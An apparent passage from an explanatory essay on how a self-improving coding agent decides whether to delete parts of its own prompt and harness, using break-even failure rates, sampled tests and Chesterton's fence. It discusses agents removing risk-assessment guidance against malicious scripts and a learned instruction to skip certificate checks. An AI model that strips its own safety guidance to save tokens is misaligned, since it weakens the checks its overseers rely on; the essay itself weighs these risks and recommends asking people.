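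The 95% level is a cautious choice. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a failure after *n* clean tests as 1/(*n* + 2). If the agent used that estimate instead of the upper bound, about 100,000 tests would be enough in the case without monitoring. But the formula assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the tests, which is hard to defend for a part that the agent already suspects is idle.

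Finally, the developers have to be willing to assign a monetary value to the loss. Few would accept a leak of medical records in exchange for any amount of money. The specification should list such losses as ones the agent may not trade for savings, and the rule applies only to other losses.

### A part that sampling can settle

OpenHands's version-control guidance covers staging and committing changes in Git, a system that records versions of code. The agent has nothing to commit when it answers a typical GAIA question. When Gao and colleagues removed only this guidance, OpenHands solved 68% of the 50 development tasks, compared with 60% for the reference. The p-value implies that the removal gained five tasks and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

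Sampling suits this case because a failure shows up as a wrong answer, which costs little. If a wrong answer costs $1 and the guidance costs one cent per task (both invented figures), the break-even failure rate is 1 in 100, and 300 tests without a failure are enough. Fifty tasks are too few, but the agent could afford to run the other 250. It could also read the record of the one lost task to see whether Git had anything to do with the failure.

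SHARP removed this guidance first, together with the file editor and a module that loads reusable instructions called skills. On the question about a library's inventory, removing all three cut total token use by 32%, and the agent still read the file in the same two steps and gave the right count. Most of the saving probably came from removing the skills module, which had added descriptions of 64 skills to the prompt. Across the validation tasks, the three removals cut average token use by 13%.

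None of this applies to a programming job, where the guidance might prevent the agent from losing somebody's work. The harness could instead include the guidance only when the working folder contains a Git repository. That check is a line of ordinary code and uses no tokens, so nearly all of the saving would remain.

### A part that is too expensive to sample

In its next batch, SHARP removed the risk-assessment guidance and two other blocks of instructions. The validation score stayed the same, and average use fell by about 16,400 tokens per task. If that drop is real and the three blocks contributed equally, the risk-assessment guidance accounts for about 5,500 of those tokens, or roughly half a cent per task at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

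Now suppose one dangerous command would cost $10,000. The break-even rate is 1 in 2 million tasks, so the agent would need 6 million clean tests. The tests would use about 675,000 tokens each and cost around $4 million in total.

The agent can do much better by creating the danger on purpose. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 contains something like a malicious script. The agent builds test tasks that all contain one, and counts how often the smaller version runs the script when the full version would not. After *m* such tests with no difference, the expected loss per task is at most

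(1 / 10,000) × (3 / *m*) × $10,000 = $3 / *m*

This is less than half a cent once *m* is above 600, and 600 tests cost about $400. The tests could also show that the guidance is worth keeping. If it prevents a dangerous command in 1 of every 100 constructed tasks, it is worth a cent per task, twice what it costs.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the weak point. The agent can't get it from the constructed tests, and attackers could raise it if they learned that the guidance was gone.

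### A part whose usage count is irrelevant

The chicken clause never selects an action, so an agent that estimated *q* from its usage log would set *q* close to zero and delete the clause for almost any saving. In the 5-and-10 problem with the bad search order, the agent would then lose 5 on every decision.

The rule is still correct here, but *q* has to measure how often the outcome would be worse without the part, which can be every time for the chicken clause.

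Comparing payoffs with and without the clause would be better than counting its uses, but the result depends on the search order. An agent tested with a harmless order would see no difference, and repeating the test would give the same result because nothing in it is random. The agent has to work through its own reasoning instead. If its search starts from the highest possible utility for every action, *q* is zero until the order changes, but with the bad order *q* is one.

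A punishment branch needs the same kind of examination.

### Options besides deletion

An agent that can't justify a deletion can still do something about the part. For the server reminder, at 1,000 tasks a day, the options look like this:

| Option | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The reminder goes on costing $10 a day | The agent also has to keep testing it |
| Disable it | The agent saves the $10 and can quickly turn the reminder back on | The old switch is a hazard, as at Knight Capital |
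| Replace it, along with whatever depends on it | Code shuts down every rented server when a task ends | The new code needs its own tests |
| Record its purpose | The next version knows which failure the reminder prevents | It saves nothing now |
| Ask a person | An engineer explains the reminder or rules on the deletion | The engineer may not know either |

Disabling the reminder has the same break-even failure rate as deleting it. If the agent restores the reminder permanently after the first failure, it can expect about 1/*q* tasks before that happens. By then it will have saved about *s*/*q* and lost *L*, so it comes out ahead only if *s* is greater than *q* × *L*. But if the monitoring works, the agent can lose at most $5 on this one part, so the developers might reasonably allow such a trial after far fewer than 1,500 tests.

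Replacing prompt text with code is often the best choice, since code that shuts down servers doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The agent should change the part and its dependents in a single edit, so that the gate tests them together. For example, one edit could remove the restore block and add the missing checks to the routine that overwrites files.

A record of the part's purpose should go in a comment or a separate file, where the model doesn't have to read it on every task. The record is most useful if it also includes when the part can be removed. For example, if a block works around a bug in an external library, the record can include a description of the bug, so that a later version of the agent can check whether the library's developers have fixed it.

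Asking a person can be much cheaper than sampling. Half an hour of an engineer's time might cost $50, which is five days of savings from removing the server reminder, while the tests without monitoring would cost $150,000. When failures are rare and expensive, the agent should usually ask a person before it tries to collect statistics.

### Chesterton's fence

Chesterton's fence is the advice not to remove a thing until its purpose is known. It comes from "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*, which Muehlenberg (2022) quotes at length in *On Chesterton’s Fence*. In the essay, a reformer finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and sends him away to think. If he comes back and can explain what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him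 destroy it.

Chesterton argues that fences don't grow by themselves. Somebody builds a fence for a reason, so a reformer who sees no point in it has probably overlooked something. Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* says that failing to see the point of a thing "only shows the limits of your understanding".

The essay defends the family against its critics, but Chesterton accepts that someone who knows how an institution arose may have grounds to remove it, because its purposes were bad, have become bad or are no longer served. This is easy to miss in the popular one-line version, which John F. Kennedy attributed to Chesterton in a 1945 notebook, according to the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*. An agent has such grounds for deleting the stored instruction to skip security checks on web connections if it knows that the instruction came from benchmark tasks with self-signed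 certificates.

MacIver (2013) compared programmers who meet unfamiliar code to the reformer. The code is ugly because it has accumulated special cases to handle real situations, and programmers are tempted to replace it with something cleaner. MacIver suspects that most social fences are silly, but wants to find out which ones are before anyone removes them.

Taken literally, the advice would make the agent keep a useless part forever, because nobody can explain the use of a part that never had one. Chesterton thought such cases very unlikely for human institutions, but his argument is weaker for agents that write their own code. A comment on *Stub*, a LessWrong post about the fence, points out that the original argument rests on the assumption that someone went to great effort and wouldn't have done so for nothing. A language model can write thirty lines of code in seconds for a few cents,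 so the existence of those lines is much weaker evidence that anybody needs them.

Keeping everything is also expensive. If an agent runs 1,000 tasks a day, forty unexplained prompt blocks that each add a cent per task would cost $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, and some would make the agent worse. Another comment on *Stub* claims that removing unexplained fences is an established practice with a decent track record. When asked how they had measured this, the commenter replied "very informally", so the claim is weak evidence.

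Knowing why somebody added a part isn't enough to justify removing it either, because the part may have acquired other uses since. For example, whoever wrote the restore block may never have known that another routine would come to rely on it. The agent also has to find out what the part does now.

Even so, finding a part's original purpose is useful because it shows the agent what to test. If the agent learns that a block guards against malicious scripts, it can run 600 tests containing malicious scripts instead of 6 million ordinary ones. It can limit the search to, for example, the edit that added the part, the reason given for it and the failed task that prompted it. If the agent finds nothing, it can apply the decision rule using the largest loss the part could plausibly prevent. For a block about report layout, that loss might be a few dollars, so the agent can disable the block and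 watch for problems. It should keep a block that handles passwords and ask someone about it.
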